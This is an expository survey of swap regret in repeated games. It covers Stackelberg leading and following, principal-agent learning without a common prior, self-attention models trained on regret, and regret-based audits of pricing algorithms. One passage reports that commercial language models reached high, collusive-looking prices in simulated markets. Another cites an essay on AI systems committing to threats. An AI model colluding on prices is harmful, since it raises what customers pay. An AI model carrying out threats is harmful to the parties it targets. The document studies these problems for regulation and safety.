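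A no-swap-regret algorithm is a sound choice for a player whose opponent leads. Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Knowledge Power?* that, in every game without weakly dominated actions, any no-swap-regret algorithm forms a stable pair with an opponent that repeats its Stackelberg strategy, adjusted slightly to avoid ties. The leader cannot gain by trying to steer the follower, and because the leader never reacts, the follower can do no better than learn the best response.

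Common algorithms with only an external-regret guarantee do not share this property. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues sketch a proof that in some auctions, exponential weights belongs to no stable pair, because the seller's best plan against it takes almost the whole surplus and the buyer would then want to switch algorithms.

A player also needs less information to follow than to lead, since a follower has to observe only its own payoffs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study this difference in a model where the stage game is drawn at random from a known list. One player knows which game was drawn, and the other has only an imperfect signal. They prove that there is always a stable pair of algorithms in which the informed player gets its Stackelberg value by leading against a no-swap-regret learner. In some cases, no stable pair gives the other player its average Stackelberg value, however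 long the game lasts.

One of their constructions, for a player with no signal, uses two equally likely games. The informed player chooses A or B, and the uninformed player chooses C or D. The informed player's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | First game: C | First game: D | Second game: C | Second game: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16, 1 | 16, -32 | 1, 1 | 0, -32 |
| B | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0.9, 0 | 0.1, 2 |

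The uninformed player's own payoffs are the same in both games, so it can't tell from them which game it is playing. If it knew, it would commit to C in the first and get 1, and commit to D in the second and get 2, for an average of 1.5. To get that average without knowing the game, it would have to infer from the informed player's behaviour when to choose D. But in the second game the informed player gets only 0.1 when the other chooses D. The informed player does better to behave as it would in the first game, so that the uninformed player chooses C and the informed player gets 1.

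The uninformed player struggles because its information comes from its opponent, who can see how the player will use it. With fully reliable information from another source, the player could reach its Stackelberg value. But for any accuracy below 100%, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues construct games in which the player gets less than that value.

These results limit the scope of earlier findings that a player can discover its Stackelberg strategy through repeated play against a no-swap-regret learner. Such a learner reveals its preferences because it responds to however the player plays. An opponent that chooses its algorithm carefully may prefer one that hides its preferences.

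In the construction above, an uninformed player using a no-swap-regret algorithm gets 1 in either game. It gives up an average of 1.5, but no stable pair could have delivered that. This gives a poorly informed agent a reason to follow, although the theorem does not show that following is its best remaining option. A player that starts with worse information is also not always in the weaker position. When neither player fully knows the game, a single round may reveal it to the player with the less accurate signal, who can then lead.

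### Why an agent may not follow even where it pays

The simplest explanation is that each player would rather lead. The inspection game and Brown and colleagues' theorems prove that this incentive exists. It is an inference that real agents decline to minimise swap regret for this reason, since the theorems assume that players know the game and can work out their Stackelberg strategies.

Slow learning is a second explanation, and simulations support it. In *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2024) compared exponential weights with Blum and Mansour's reduction in games of 1,000 rounds, using the same learning rate for both. In one game, Battle of the Sexes, two players each get 0 unless they make the same choice, which gives 1 to the player who prefers it and 0.1 to the other. Exponential weights averaged a payoff of 0.70 and the no-swap-regret algorithm 0.36.

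With two actions, both algorithms have low swap regret in the long run, so the difference came from speed. The reduction divides each round's payoffs among its components, so each component learns more slowly, at first by a factor roughly equal to the number of actions. The faster learner settled on its preferred action while the other was still experimenting, and so became the leader. When Xu and colleagues raised the no-swap-regret algorithm's learning rate to compensate, exponential weights averaged 0.53 and its opponent 0.55.

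Their results for second-price auctions show how this affects the choice of algorithm. The table gives the average payoffs of two bidders who each valued the item at 1.

| | Opponent uses exponential weights | Opponent uses no-swap-regret |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.41, 0.01 |
| No-swap-regret | 0.01, 0.41 | 0.10, 0.10 |

Each bidder earns more with exponential weights whatever the other uses, but both would earn more if both used the slower no-swap-regret algorithm, because bids would take longer to rise. Which algorithm earns more depends on the game and the tuning. In first-price auctions with the same learning rate, a bidder facing exponential weights earned an average of 0.11 with the no-swap-regret algorithm and 0.07 with exponential weights. When Xu and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by 20 to match the 20 possible bids, the no-swap-regret algorithm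 earned 0.16 in the second-price contest and exponential weights earned 0.03. These experiments show that speed can matter more than a long-run guarantee over 1,000 rounds, but they don't affect the long-run theorems.

A leader also needs time to approach its Stackelberg value against a no-swap-regret learner. If the learner's swap regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, the leader's total shortfall in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' construction is of order $T^{3/4}$. Ignoring constants, that is an average of 0.1 per round over 10,000 rounds.

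Not knowing the payoffs may also discourage agents from adopting no-swap-regret algorithms. A player needs both payoff tables to check whether a pair of these algorithms is stable, or whether a manipulable algorithm would earn it more, as in the four-level contract. Other algorithms are also undominated, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that a learner with some idea of what its opponent wants may do better with one of them. The claim that agents reject no-swap-regret algorithms because of such beliefs is again an inference.

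### Commitments that others cannot see or trust

The metagame assumes that both players announce their algorithms and cannot change them. In practice, a company may keep its program secret or replace it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also note that players may find it computationally hard to communicate their algorithms to each other, or to verify that two algorithms are in equilibrium.

A no-swap-regret learner is still protected when its algorithm is secret, because the limit on what an optimizer can gain applies whether or not the optimizer knows the algorithm. But a secret algorithm can't discourage an opponent from trying to steer the learner. An opponent that doesn't know what it faces may waste hundreds of rounds on a failed attempt, leaving both players worse off. An agent that expects this has less to gain from adopting the algorithm. This is an inference from the theory, not a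 theorem about the metagame.

A leader playing against a learner does not need to be believed, because the learner responds to what the leader actually does. Suppose the inspector checks 40 per cent of the time for 1,000 rounds, while the worker complies, and then stops inspecting. Over those 1,000 rounds, shirking would have earned the worker about 200 less than complying. Without inspections, shirking earns 1 more per round than complying, so a worker using exponential weights starts to shirk about 200 rounds later. At that point the inspector has checked a third of the time overall and averaged 2.67 per round, exactly its Stackelberg value. The inspector has gained nothing lasting by breaking its commitment, because the worker enforces the policy by responding to past payoffs.

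Credibility matters much more when the follower can reconsider its algorithm. In Chicken, a driver facing an opponent that always dares gets 2 per round by swerving. The driver might dare instead, hoping the opponent will give way. If the opponent is committed to daring, both get 0 per round. If the opponent gives way for good, the driver gets 7 per round from then on. Over a long game, daring is worthwhile if the driver thinks the chance that the opponent is committed is below 5/7. An opponent that is committed, and wrongly expects the driver to believe it, will crash in every round.

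*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, an essay on how developers might keep their AI systems from destructive conflict, describes the same danger for threats. A system that has committed to a threat may overestimate how strongly its target believes in the commitment, and then have to carry out the threat. In the essay's model, this does not happen if both sides agree on the probability that the commitment is real. The essay suggests that developers could agree in advance on how their systems should form such beliefs from shared evidence, at least for the most dangerous encounters. Its argument rests on a simple model and is not about no-swap-regret learners.

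### Failure to coordinate, and what a requirement could add

The essay models developers as players in a "learning game", where each player's strategy is a learning algorithm. Such a game usually has many equilibria. Two teams may each succeed, by their own standards, in training their systems to behave fairly, but the systems may still do badly together if the teams' ideas of fairness lead to different equilibria. The essay therefore argues that nobody can judge an agent's safety without considering the agents it will meet.

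The inspection game has the same problem on a small scale. In one stable arrangement the inspector leads and the worker follows, and in another the roles are reversed. Each player prefers the arrangement in which it leads, and the rules of the game don't determine which one they reach. If both insist on leading, the inspector gets 1.17 less than in its preferred arrangement, and the worker gets 0.5 less than in its own.

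Coordination is easier when the players want the same outcome and at least one of them learns. In the Stag Hunt, two no-swap-regret learners may settle on hunting hare and get 0.5 each. One of them can change this on its own by hunting stag in every round. It gets only 0.1 per round until the other learns to hunt stag too, and 1 per round after that.

Requiring a player to minimise swap regret is redundant if doing so benefits the player whatever its opponent does. The requirement can change the outcome when both players would gain from being restricted together, but each would break the restriction if left to choose. The two bidders in the second-price auction earned 0.10 each when both used the slower no-swap-regret algorithm, but each had a reason to switch, and if both had switched they would have earned only 0.02 each. The two producers in Kolumbus and Nisan's example face the same problem.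 A rule that held both to low swap regret at their true costs would stop them from misleading their agents and raise each producer's profit from 0.02 to 0.028.

This would come at the expense of the producers' customers, since the price would rise from 0.60 to about 0.67. Where low swap regret lowers prices instead, sellers have a reason to resist it. A seller's refusal to adopt the algorithm is therefore weak evidence about whether a rule requiring it would benefit everyone else.

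## Swap regret as an assumption about how agents behave

Economists can treat low swap regret as a description of any agent sensible enough not to keep making an avoidable mistake, without asking whether the agent would choose an algorithm that guarantees it. In a principal-agent problem, a principal sets a policy, an agent responds, and both payoffs may depend on a state of the world that the agent does not know. The usual theory assumes a common prior, meaning that both sides hold the same beliefs about the state and know that they do. Low swap regret can replace this much stronger assumption.

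### A drug trial without a common prior

Camara and colleagues give the example of a drug company designing a clinical trial for a regulator. The company wants every drug approved. The regulator gets 1 for approving a good drug or rejecting a bad one, and 0 otherwise. Suppose both believe that a third of drugs are good. Without a trial, the regulator rejects everything. With a trial that reveals quality perfectly, it approves a third. The company does best with a trial that recommends approval for every good drug and half of the bad ones. A recommended drug is then equally likely to be good or bad, so the regulator is indifferent between approving and rejecting it. If it follows the recommendations, it approves two thirds of all drugs.

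This design is fragile. A regulator who believes that only 30 per cent of drugs are good would put the chance that a recommended drug is good at 0.30/0.65, or 46 per cent, and would approve nothing.

Camara and colleagues drop the prior and let the two sides meet repeatedly. The drugs can arrive in any order, and both sides learn each drug's true quality after the decision. In each round, the company

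1. forecasts the next drug's quality from the record of past drugs, using a calibrated method based on Blum and Mansour's algorithm,
2. treats this forecast as if it were a common prior,
3. chooses the trial with the best worst-case result, allowing for a regulator whose response falls short of the best one by up to a margin $\varepsilon$.

The company judges itself by its policy regret for not having used one trial throughout.

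### Why low external regret is not enough

The regulator sees the trial before deciding, so its external regret is how much worse it does than the best fixed rule for responding to each trial. A regulator can keep this regret low and still defeat any method the company uses.

Suppose slightly fewer than half of all drugs are good, and the regulator can tell which. It either uses this knowledge and approves only the good drugs, or ignores it and follows the company's recommendations. The first trial and the first drug's quality determine which it does for the rest of the game. The regulator has no external regret either way, because approving only the good drugs is always right, and following the recommendations is the best fixed rule when it does that. But the company can get nearly every drug approved if the regulator ignores its knowledge, and only about half if the regulator uses it. Whichever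 trial the company runs first, the first drug's quality could make the regulator use its knowledge, and the company would then lose almost half its approvals for the rest of the game.

Ordinary swap regret doesn't rule this out either, because an agent that always responds in the same way has no more swap regret than external regret. Camara and colleagues therefore define a stronger measure, counterfactual internal regret. Let $\pi_t$ be the principal's policy in round $t$, $a_t$ the agent's response and $s_t$ the state. Let $I_t$ record the policy, the response, and also how the agent would have responded in that round if the principal had used each of the fixed policies throughout. The critic may choose a different replacement for each value of $I_t$:

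$$\text{counterfactual internal regret} = \max_h \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u(h(I_t),\pi_t,s_t) - u(a_t,\pi_t,s_t)\bigr],$$

where $u$ is the agent's payoff. In the example, the regulator that ignores its knowledge would have approved exactly the good drugs after a different first trial. Those hypothetical decisions are part of $I_t$, so the critic can use them to tell good drugs from bad. The regulator is right about half the time when it could always have been right, so its counterfactual internal regret is about 1/2 per round.

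This condition applies only to the states that occur. An agent with well-calibrated beliefs meets it without running any learning algorithm. If the principal publishes forecasts, an agent can also meet it by best-responding to them.

### What the principal can count on

The principal's guarantee depends on what the agent knows. Suppose the agent in Camara and colleagues' model has low counterfactual internal regret and no useful private information. With some restrictions on the stage game, the principal's regret per round is then at most of order

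$$\varepsilon + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\bigl(\text{agent's regret} + \text{forecast error}\bigr).$$

The first term is what the principal loses by being cautious. The second accounts for the agent possibly making bigger mistakes than the principal allowed for. If the bracket equals $x$, the best margin is $\sqrt{x}$, which gives a bound of $2\sqrt{x}$. As the agent's regret and the forecast error go to zero, the principal's average payoff approaches what it would have earned under a common prior that matched the actual frequencies of the states.

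The principal's problem is harder when the agent has private information. The principal can choose a policy that is safe whatever the agent knows, but the principal's regret may then never vanish. In the drug example, the safe policy is the trial that reveals everything. If a third of drugs are good, the regulator approves a third of them instead of two thirds, so the company's regret can stay as high as 1/3 per round.

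### Simpler forecasts and fewer near-ties

Full calibration is hard to achieve because it has to hold for every possible forecast. With probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible forecasts for two states but 92,378 for ten. In *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents*, Collina, Roth and Shao (2023) showed that a weaker condition is enough. For each combination of a policy and an expected response, the principal's forecasts only have to be right on average over the rounds in which they lead to that combination. With 20 policies and 10 responses, there are about 200 combinations, however many states there are. The principal's regret bound then grows in proportion to the number of states, whereas the earlier bound grew exponentially.

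In Collina and colleagues' version, the principal announces its policy and recommends an action, which the agent may ignore. They replace counterfactual internal regret with two conditions. The first is low contextual swap regret, for which the critic may choose a different replacement for each combination of policy, recommendation and action. An agent can achieve this by running a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each pair of policy and recommendation, or by following the recommendations. The second condition rules out secret information. Among rounds with the same policy and recommendation, the agent's actions must look unrelated to the state, apart from an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ over $n$ rounds.

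Together, these conditions are weaker than assuming that agents best-respond to a common prior. But low contextual swap regret alone isn't enough. Collina and colleagues give a simple contract problem in which every mechanism that lets agents guarantee vanishing swap regret leaves the principal with non-vanishing regret against some agent with that guarantee.

The best trial in the drug example leaves the regulator indifferent about recommended drugs, so a tiny error could make it reject them all. Camara and colleagues deal with such near-ties by restricting the games they consider. Collina and colleagues instead look for stable policies, under which any other response either leaves the agent substantially worse off or makes almost no difference to the principal. For example, the company could recommend 45 per cent of bad drugs instead of 50. A recommended drug is then good with probability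 0.53, and the regulator approves 63 per cent of all drugs instead of 67. Good stable policies always exist for persuasion problems with two states and for linear contracts, which pay the agent a fixed share of revenue. Some games have none, and the principal then still needs an assumption about near-ties.

### How much a principal can earn from a learning agent

Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, return to states with fixed probabilities but drop the assumption that the principal can commit. In each round, the agent first decides how it will respond to each possible signal, and the principal may take advantage of this. Contextual regret lets the critic choose one replacement action for each signal, and contextual swap regret allows one for each combination of signal and action.

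Let $V$ be the principal's Stackelberg value and $\delta$ the agent's regret per round. Lin and Chen prove two bounds for agents without private information, provided that no action of the agent is weakly dominated and some technical conditions hold:

- If the agent has low contextual regret, the principal can secure at least $V - O(\sqrt{\delta})$ by using the same strategy in every round.
- If the agent has low contextual swap regret, the principal cannot earn more than $V + O(\delta)$, even if it knows the agent's algorithm and changes its strategy over time.

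In a game with an ordinary payoff table and payoffs between $-B$ and $B$, the first bound is $V - 4B\sqrt{\delta/G}$ and the second is $V + 2B\delta/G$. Here $G$ measures how strongly the principal can influence the agent's choice. For each of the agent's actions, the principal has some strategy that makes that action better for the agent than every other action by at least $G$.

The bounds differ because the agent's mistakes can be rare but each can greatly reduce the principal's payoff. An agent that falls short by $\delta$ on average may make mistakes of size $\sqrt{\delta}$ in a share $\sqrt{\delta}$ of rounds. In the drug example, if a third of drugs are good, the company's Stackelberg value is 0.667 approvals per round.

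| Regulator's regret per round | Least the company can secure | Most it can earn if this is swap regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.513 | 0.677 |
| 0.0001 | 0.650 | 0.667 |

When the regret is 0.01, the company should recommend only 38 per cent of bad drugs. Rejecting every recommended drug would then lower the regulator's payoff by 0.082 per round, so the regulator can reject about 12 per cent of them without its regret exceeding 0.01. The company recommends 58.5 per cent of all drugs, and the regulator approves at least 51.3 per cent of all drugs.

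In this example, the regulator's loss from being cautious is proportional to the square root of its margin for error. Camara and colleagues' main theorems assume that the loss is proportional to the margin itself. More general versions of the theorems drop that assumption but give slower convergence. Convergence can also be very slow in Lin and Chen's setting. If the agent's regret per round falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, the principal's shortfall may fall only as $1/T^{1/4}$, so reducing it tenfold would take 10,000 times as many rounds.

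Low swap regret does not improve the first bound, since Lin and Chen show that the square root is unavoidable even with low swap regret. It matters for the second bound, because without it the principal can sometimes earn far more than $V$. They show this with a sender who sees which of two equally likely states has occurred and sends one of two signals to a receiver. The table lists the sender's payoff first. It uses 0 for the sender's payoff from M in both states, as their calculation requires, and 0.1 for a small constant.

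| State | Receiver plays L | Receiver plays M | Receiver plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0.1 | 0, -1 | -2, 0 |
| B | 0, -1 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

The sender wants the receiver to play R in state B. But a receiver that thinks B is more likely than A prefers M, so the sender's Stackelberg value is 0.

Suppose the receiver runs a separate mean-based algorithm for each signal. For 500 rounds, the sender uses signal 1 for state A and signal 2 for state B, and the receiver learns to answer signal 1 with L and signal 2 with M. The sender then reverses the signals for another 500 rounds. Signal 1 now means B, but the receiver's record for that signal still counts heavily against M. After about 25 more uses of signal 1, the receiver switches from L to R and plays R for about 225 rounds. The sender earns about 450 in total, or 0.45 per round. The receiver would have gained about 225 by playing M instead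 of R after signal 1, and this gain is its contextual swap regret.

A receiver with low contextual swap regret would soon have noticed what the signal now meant. The sender could then do no better in the long run than reveal information honestly under a fixed scheme. The sender would not need the power to commit, because the receiver learns what each signal means from experience.

### Would a patient agent keep its regret low?

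A far-sighted agent may have good reason to violate the assumption. The buyer in the first section, for example, turns down a fair price in the hope of a lower one. If the agent's behaviour affects the principal's later policies, low swap regret may be evidence that the agent is short-sighted.

Camara and colleagues address this by having the principal base its policy on past states and never on the agent's past responses. The agent then can't change tomorrow's offer by holding out today. Regret with the principal's policies held fixed therefore equals policy regret, so lowering it always benefits the agent. The agent has no incentive to abandon a no-swap-regret algorithm, as it might have had in the previous section. The principal gives up little, because its regret still vanishes when the agent has no private information.

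The same defence applies to Lin and Chen's first bound, which the principal achieves with a fixed strategy, but not to their second, where the principal may react to everything the agent does. A patient agent might then earn more by violating the assumption, for example by refusing to work until the principal offers better terms.

A principal often can't ignore the agent's behaviour. If a worker makes no effort and a project fails, the employer may never learn whether effort would have saved it. The employer then has to learn from its own payoffs, which depend on what the worker did. Several agents can also influence one another even if the principal ignores them. Camara and colleagues suggest that this matters less when there are many agents and the outcome reveals little about any one of them, but they leave a general theory of behaviour under responsive policies to future work.

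Another defence relies on agents being impatient. Collina and colleagues point to work by Nika Haghtalab and others on agents that value future payoffs less than present ones. If the principal is slow to act on what it learns, such an agent has little to gain from misleading it. However, the regret bounds in that work grow without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

### Regret in auctions and experiments

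Most measurements of real behaviour concern external regret. Bids in online advertising auctions often rise and fall in cycles, which does not look like an equilibrium of a single auction. In 2015, Denis Nekipelov, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos therefore proposed a method for finding which values for the advertised item could explain bidders' bids, assuming only that the bidders have low external regret.

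As Hartline describes it, the analyst knows the bids and the auction rules but neither the bidder's value $v$ nor its regret $r$. For each alternative bid $z$, the analyst calculates how much more the bidder won on average than it would have won with $z$, $\Delta x(z)$, and how much more it paid, $\Delta p(z)$. The value and the regret must then satisfy

$$v\,\Delta x(z) - \Delta p(z) \;\ge\; -r \quad\text{for every } z.$$

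For example, suppose a bidder averages 0.30 clicks and pays 0.15 per auction. A higher bid would have won 0.40 clicks for 0.20, and a lower bid 0.20 clicks for 0.09. If the bidder does not regret passing up the higher bid, it values a click at 0.50 at most. If it does not regret passing up the lower bid, it values a click at 0.60 or more. No value satisfies both conditions, so the bidder must have some regret. The smallest possible regret is 0.005 per auction, at a value of 0.55. If the analyst allows a regret of 0.02, any value from 0.40 to 0.70 is possible.

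This method can provide evidence against low swap regret but can't establish it, because the smallest external regret that fits the data is only a lower bound on swap regret. It also explains the bids by choosing the bidder's value that makes the estimated regret as small as possible.

Some evidence suggests that assuming low external regret helps predict behaviour. Hartline reports that in 2017 Noam Nisan and Gali Noti applied a related method to several experiments with human subjects, and that it predicted better than classical models. In 2021, Noti and Syrgkanis predicted how bidders in advertising auctions would respond to changes, such as a different supply, better than classical econometric methods did. Neither result shows that people or bidders have low swap regret. Hartline does describe methods for estimating the swap regret of pricing algorithms, as part of proposals to regulate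 them.

### Language models and training on swap regret

*Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* recounts earlier tests of language models that had no special training. In 2024, Chanwoo Park and colleagues found that the models' external regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds when payoffs did not follow fixed probabilities, which implies that swap regret grew at least as fast. Other studies from 2024 and 2025 found that models explored too little or adapted badly to changing conditions. These results are out of date, since current models are much more capable.

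The July 2026 study trains a far smaller model to minimise regret directly. The model is a single layer of self-attention, the component that language models use to combine information from different parts of their input. It receives the losses of every action in past rounds and produces a mixed strategy for the next round. The training procedure draws random losses, calculates the model's regret over a whole game, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the square of that regret. It uses no examples of learning algorithms.

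For external regret, the study proves that the model behaves exactly like a form of exponential weights at one setting of its parameters where the training gradient is zero. When the researchers trained a model from random starting parameters on games with three actions and 20 rounds, its mixed strategies differed from those of the best-fitting exponential weights by an average of only 2.7 per cent of the probability.

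For swap regret, the model has one attention head per action. Each head recommends a mixed strategy, and a final step finds the stationary distribution of these recommendations, as in Blum and Mansour's reduction. The study proves that the training gradient is also zero at weights that make the whole model carry out this reduction. The proof does not show that training will find these weights, and it assumes that the training losses are independent draws from a normal distribution.

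The researchers also measured regret in games between copies of the swap-regret model, which they trained from random starting weights. The copies played a weighted version of rock-paper-scissors for 20 rounds. The first measure below is internal regret, the largest gain per round from replacing one action with another. The second is swap regret, which allows a full swap function.

| Strategy | Gain from one replacement | Gain from a full swap function |
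|---|---|---|
| Uniform random play | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Trained model | 0.063 | 0.096 |
| Trained model before rescaling | 0.097 | 0.163 |

Uniform play's swap regret equals its external regret because its mixed strategy never changes. Training reduced internal regret by 44 per cent compared with uniform play, almost matching Blum and Mansour's algorithm at 0.062, but it reduced swap regret by only 14 per cent. The reduction in swap regret required multiplying the learned learning rate by three, the number of actions, because each head received smaller losses during play than in training. Without this correction, the model had more swap regret than uniform play. In a game this small, an agent that needs low swap regret can run Blum and Mansour's algorithm without any training.

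## Swap regret as a rule for pricing algorithms

When rival sellers all keep their swap regret low, their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium of the one-round pricing game. A regulator could therefore try to prevent collusion by requiring low swap regret. The idea has attracted interest because some pricing algorithms reach high prices without communicating or being programmed to collude.

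### Experiments with pricing algorithms

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three co-authors published the best-known experiment, in which two simulated sellers set prices by Q-learning. This method estimates the value of each action in each situation, counting both immediate and expected future payoffs. The situation here was the pair of prices from the previous round. Demand was logit, so the cheaper seller got a larger share of customers but not all of them.

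Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, report that the sellers typically captured about 70 per cent of the gap between competitive profit and monopoly profit. For example, a market of this type might have a unit cost of 1, a quality of 2 for both products, a value of 0 for not buying, and a price sensitivity of 4. Each seller would then earn 0.223 per round at the competitive price of 1.47 and 0.337 at the monopoly price of 1.92. Capturing 70 per cent of the gap would give each seller 0.303, at a price of about 1.70.

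Calvano's sellers sustained these prices with a pattern similar to tit-for-tat. Each learned that cutting its price led to both sellers charging less, so it avoided price cuts. The program's source code would not have revealed this pattern.

In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer let commercial language models set prices in the same kind of market, and the models also reached high prices. Other follow-ups found similar behaviour when sellers observed the market imperfectly or took turns changing prices. In 2026, Luo and colleagues found that Q-learning sellers and language models reach high prices in far fewer rounds if they start from pre-trained strategies. This weakens the objection that algorithms learn to collude too slowly for it to matter in practice.

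Prices can also rise without any punishment. John Asker and colleagues studied Q-learning sellers that did not observe past prices and so could not react to a price cut. Each seller treated its payoffs as drawn from fixed probabilities, although its rivals were changing their prices too. A seller's estimate of what a low price earns may therefore date from a time when its rival also charged a low price. Prices were competitive when sellers learned what every price would have earned, but high when they learned only what their chosen price earned. In 2022, Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz found a similar effect in auctions, where Q-learning bidders can bid below the competitive level.

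Some researchers doubt that these sellers learn to collude. Arnoud den Boer and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the simulations did not show that Calvano's algorithm systematically learns to collude. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin showed that too little exploration can produce prices that only look collusive. Customers pay more in either case, and there is some evidence of higher prices in real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that petrol prices in Germany rose substantially where both stations in a local duopoly had switched to algorithmic pricing.

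Sellers might also hope to keep prices high by ignoring their rivals. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) simulate two sellers that estimate demand only from their own prices and sales. The competitive price in their market is 1.56, and the collusive price, which maximises joint profit, is 2.08. The same procedure ended near the competitive price in one run, near the collusive price in another and at neither in a third. But a seller that includes its rival's price in its estimates earns more whatever the rival does, and when both sellers do so, prices become competitive. This removes one reason to expect collusion, though only for sellers that maximise each round's revenue separately, unlike Calvano's sellers, which looked further ahead.

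### What US law leaves out

As Hartline, Long and Zhang explain in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), US courts now require evidence of an express agreement before they hold sellers liable for fixing prices. Tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high merely by anticipating one another's reactions, is not illegal in itself, partly because courts lack a workable remedy. In a 1988 case, Judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors".

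Low swap regret is close to such an order. Swap regret compares each price a seller charged with the alternatives while holding its competitors' prices fixed, so the seller cannot justify a high price by arguing that a cut would have started a price war.

Hartline and colleagues propose counting a seller as competitive if its swap regret per round, which they call calibrated regret, goes to zero. A seller can meet this standard whatever its rivals do by running an algorithm such as Blum and Mansour's. It could not guarantee a Nash equilibrium on its own, because that also depends on its rivals. The standard also lets sellers use what they know. If two hotels raise their prices on weekdays because business travellers pay more, their prices move together, but neither has any regret.

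Low external regret is too weak a standard for sellers with such knowledge. Suppose sellers A and B have costs of 0.1 and 0.2 per unit. Each customer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1 and buys the one that offers the larger surplus, or nothing if neither offers any. Competitive prices are about 0.50 for A and 0.55 for B, while prices of about 0.60 and 0.66 would maximise the sellers' combined profit.

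Now suppose A can recognise customers who value neither product above 0.5. B always charges 0.66, while A charges these customers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. A averages 0.178 per round, slightly more than the 0.177 it would have earned from the best single price, 0.52. Its external regret is negative even though it charges three quarters of customers a collusive price. But A would have earned 0.019 more per round if it had charged 0.52 each time it charged 0.66, so it has positive swap regret.

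The proposal also rules out algorithms that many programmers would consider sensible. For example, an algorithm that minimises policy regret may learn to cooperate with a rival that plays tit-for-tat, and Hartline and colleagues regard such cooperation between sellers as collusion.

### Inferring costs and regret from data

The proposed audit uses only a seller's own records. For each round, the seller logs the probability with which it chose each price, the price it posted and how much it sold. The auditor then

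1. estimates demand at every price from these records, in the same way as the bandit algorithms described earlier,
2. calculates the seller's swap regret for each cost it might have,
3. picks the cost in the plausible range that gives the lowest regret,
4. adds a margin for error and passes the seller if the total is at most twice the target.

Step 3 gives the seller the benefit of the doubt because a regulator often can't tell what a unit costs to make. It extends the previous section's method for inferring bidders' values, which used external regret, to swap regret and to records that don't show what other prices would have earned.

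Suppose A always charges 0.60 and B always charges 0.65, and prices come in steps of 0.05. Both sellers charge more than their competitive prices. Assume also that the auditor has enough data to know A's demand exactly.

| Cost the auditor assumes for A | A's best price against 0.65 | A's regret per round from charging 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (true cost) | 0.50 | 0.0061 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.0031 |
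| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.0006 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.0019 |

At its true cost, A has positive regret. But a seller with a cost of 0.25 would be right to charge 0.60, so A passes if the auditor considers that cost plausible. The audit's outcome therefore depends heavily on how well the regulator can narrow down A's cost.

### How much data the audit needs

Let $N$ be the number of possible prices, $\bar p$ the highest price, $r$ the target regret, $\pi$ the smallest probability with which the seller posts any price, and $\delta$ the accepted chance of a wrong verdict. The main theorem in the 2024 paper states that the audit reliably passes sellers with regret of at most $r$, and fails those with regret of at least $2r$ at every plausible cost, after

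$$T = 2\ln\frac{2N^2}{\delta}\left(\frac{N\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi}+1\right)^2$$

rounds. Suppose there are 10 prices, the highest is 1, the seller posts each at least 1 per cent of the time, and the target and the chance of error are both 0.05. The simplified bound in Hartline's review, $(N\bar p/\pi r)^2\ln(N/\delta)$, comes to about 2 billion rounds before constants. The full formula gives 6.8 billion. The proof in the appendix uses half the target regret, which raises the number to 27 billion. A seller that changed its price every second would need about 215 years to complete 6.8 billion rounds.

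An honest seller could not pass much sooner. The test includes the margin for error from step 4, and with prices this rare, that margin stays above 0.1, twice the target, for the first 1.7 billion rounds. During those rounds, even a seller with an estimated regret of zero would fail.

The margin is large because rarely posted prices give very noisy estimates. Posting them more often would help, but experimenting costs money. By the paper's bound, posting each of 10 prices an extra 1 per cent of the time can raise a seller's regret by as much as 0.1, which alone exceeds the target. Cutting the extra share to 0.1 per cent lowers that maximum to 0.01 but requires about 100 times as many rounds.

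A target of 0.05 is also too loose to catch A in the example above, whose regret was only 0.006. Collusion can be profitable even when each seller's regret is small. When A and B charge 0.60 and 0.65 instead of 0.50 and 0.55, A's profit rises from 0.159 to 0.169 per round and B's from 0.114 to 0.122. To be sure of failing A at its true cost, the auditor would need a target of about 0.003. With the other figures unchanged, the formula then gives nearly 2 trillion rounds.

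These numbers come from a worst-case analysis that assumes almost nothing about demand. A regulator that knew more about a market could design a test that needs less data. In its present form, the audit could work only in online markets with enormous numbers of transactions.

### A more lenient audit, and collusion that passes it

The 2024 test requires a seller to post every price with some probability in every round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement. Its test relies on the fact that sellers don't sell more by raising their price. If a shop charges 2.99 and never 3.00, it would have sold no more at 3.00 than it did at 2.99, and the auditor assumes it would have sold the same amount. This assumption gives the seller's pessimistic regret, the highest regret consistent with its records.

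Avoiding 3.00 then adds at most one cent of regret per unit sold, but avoiding a wide range of prices adds much more. Suppose A always charges 0.50, its best price against B's 0.65. It sells 0.439 units per round and earns 0.176. Going by its records alone, it could have sold just as much at 0.95 and earned 0.373, so its pessimistic regret is about 0.20. To pass the test, A still has to try higher prices now and then. The 2025 paper proves that no test that reliably fails sellers with lasting regret can be more lenient in the long run.

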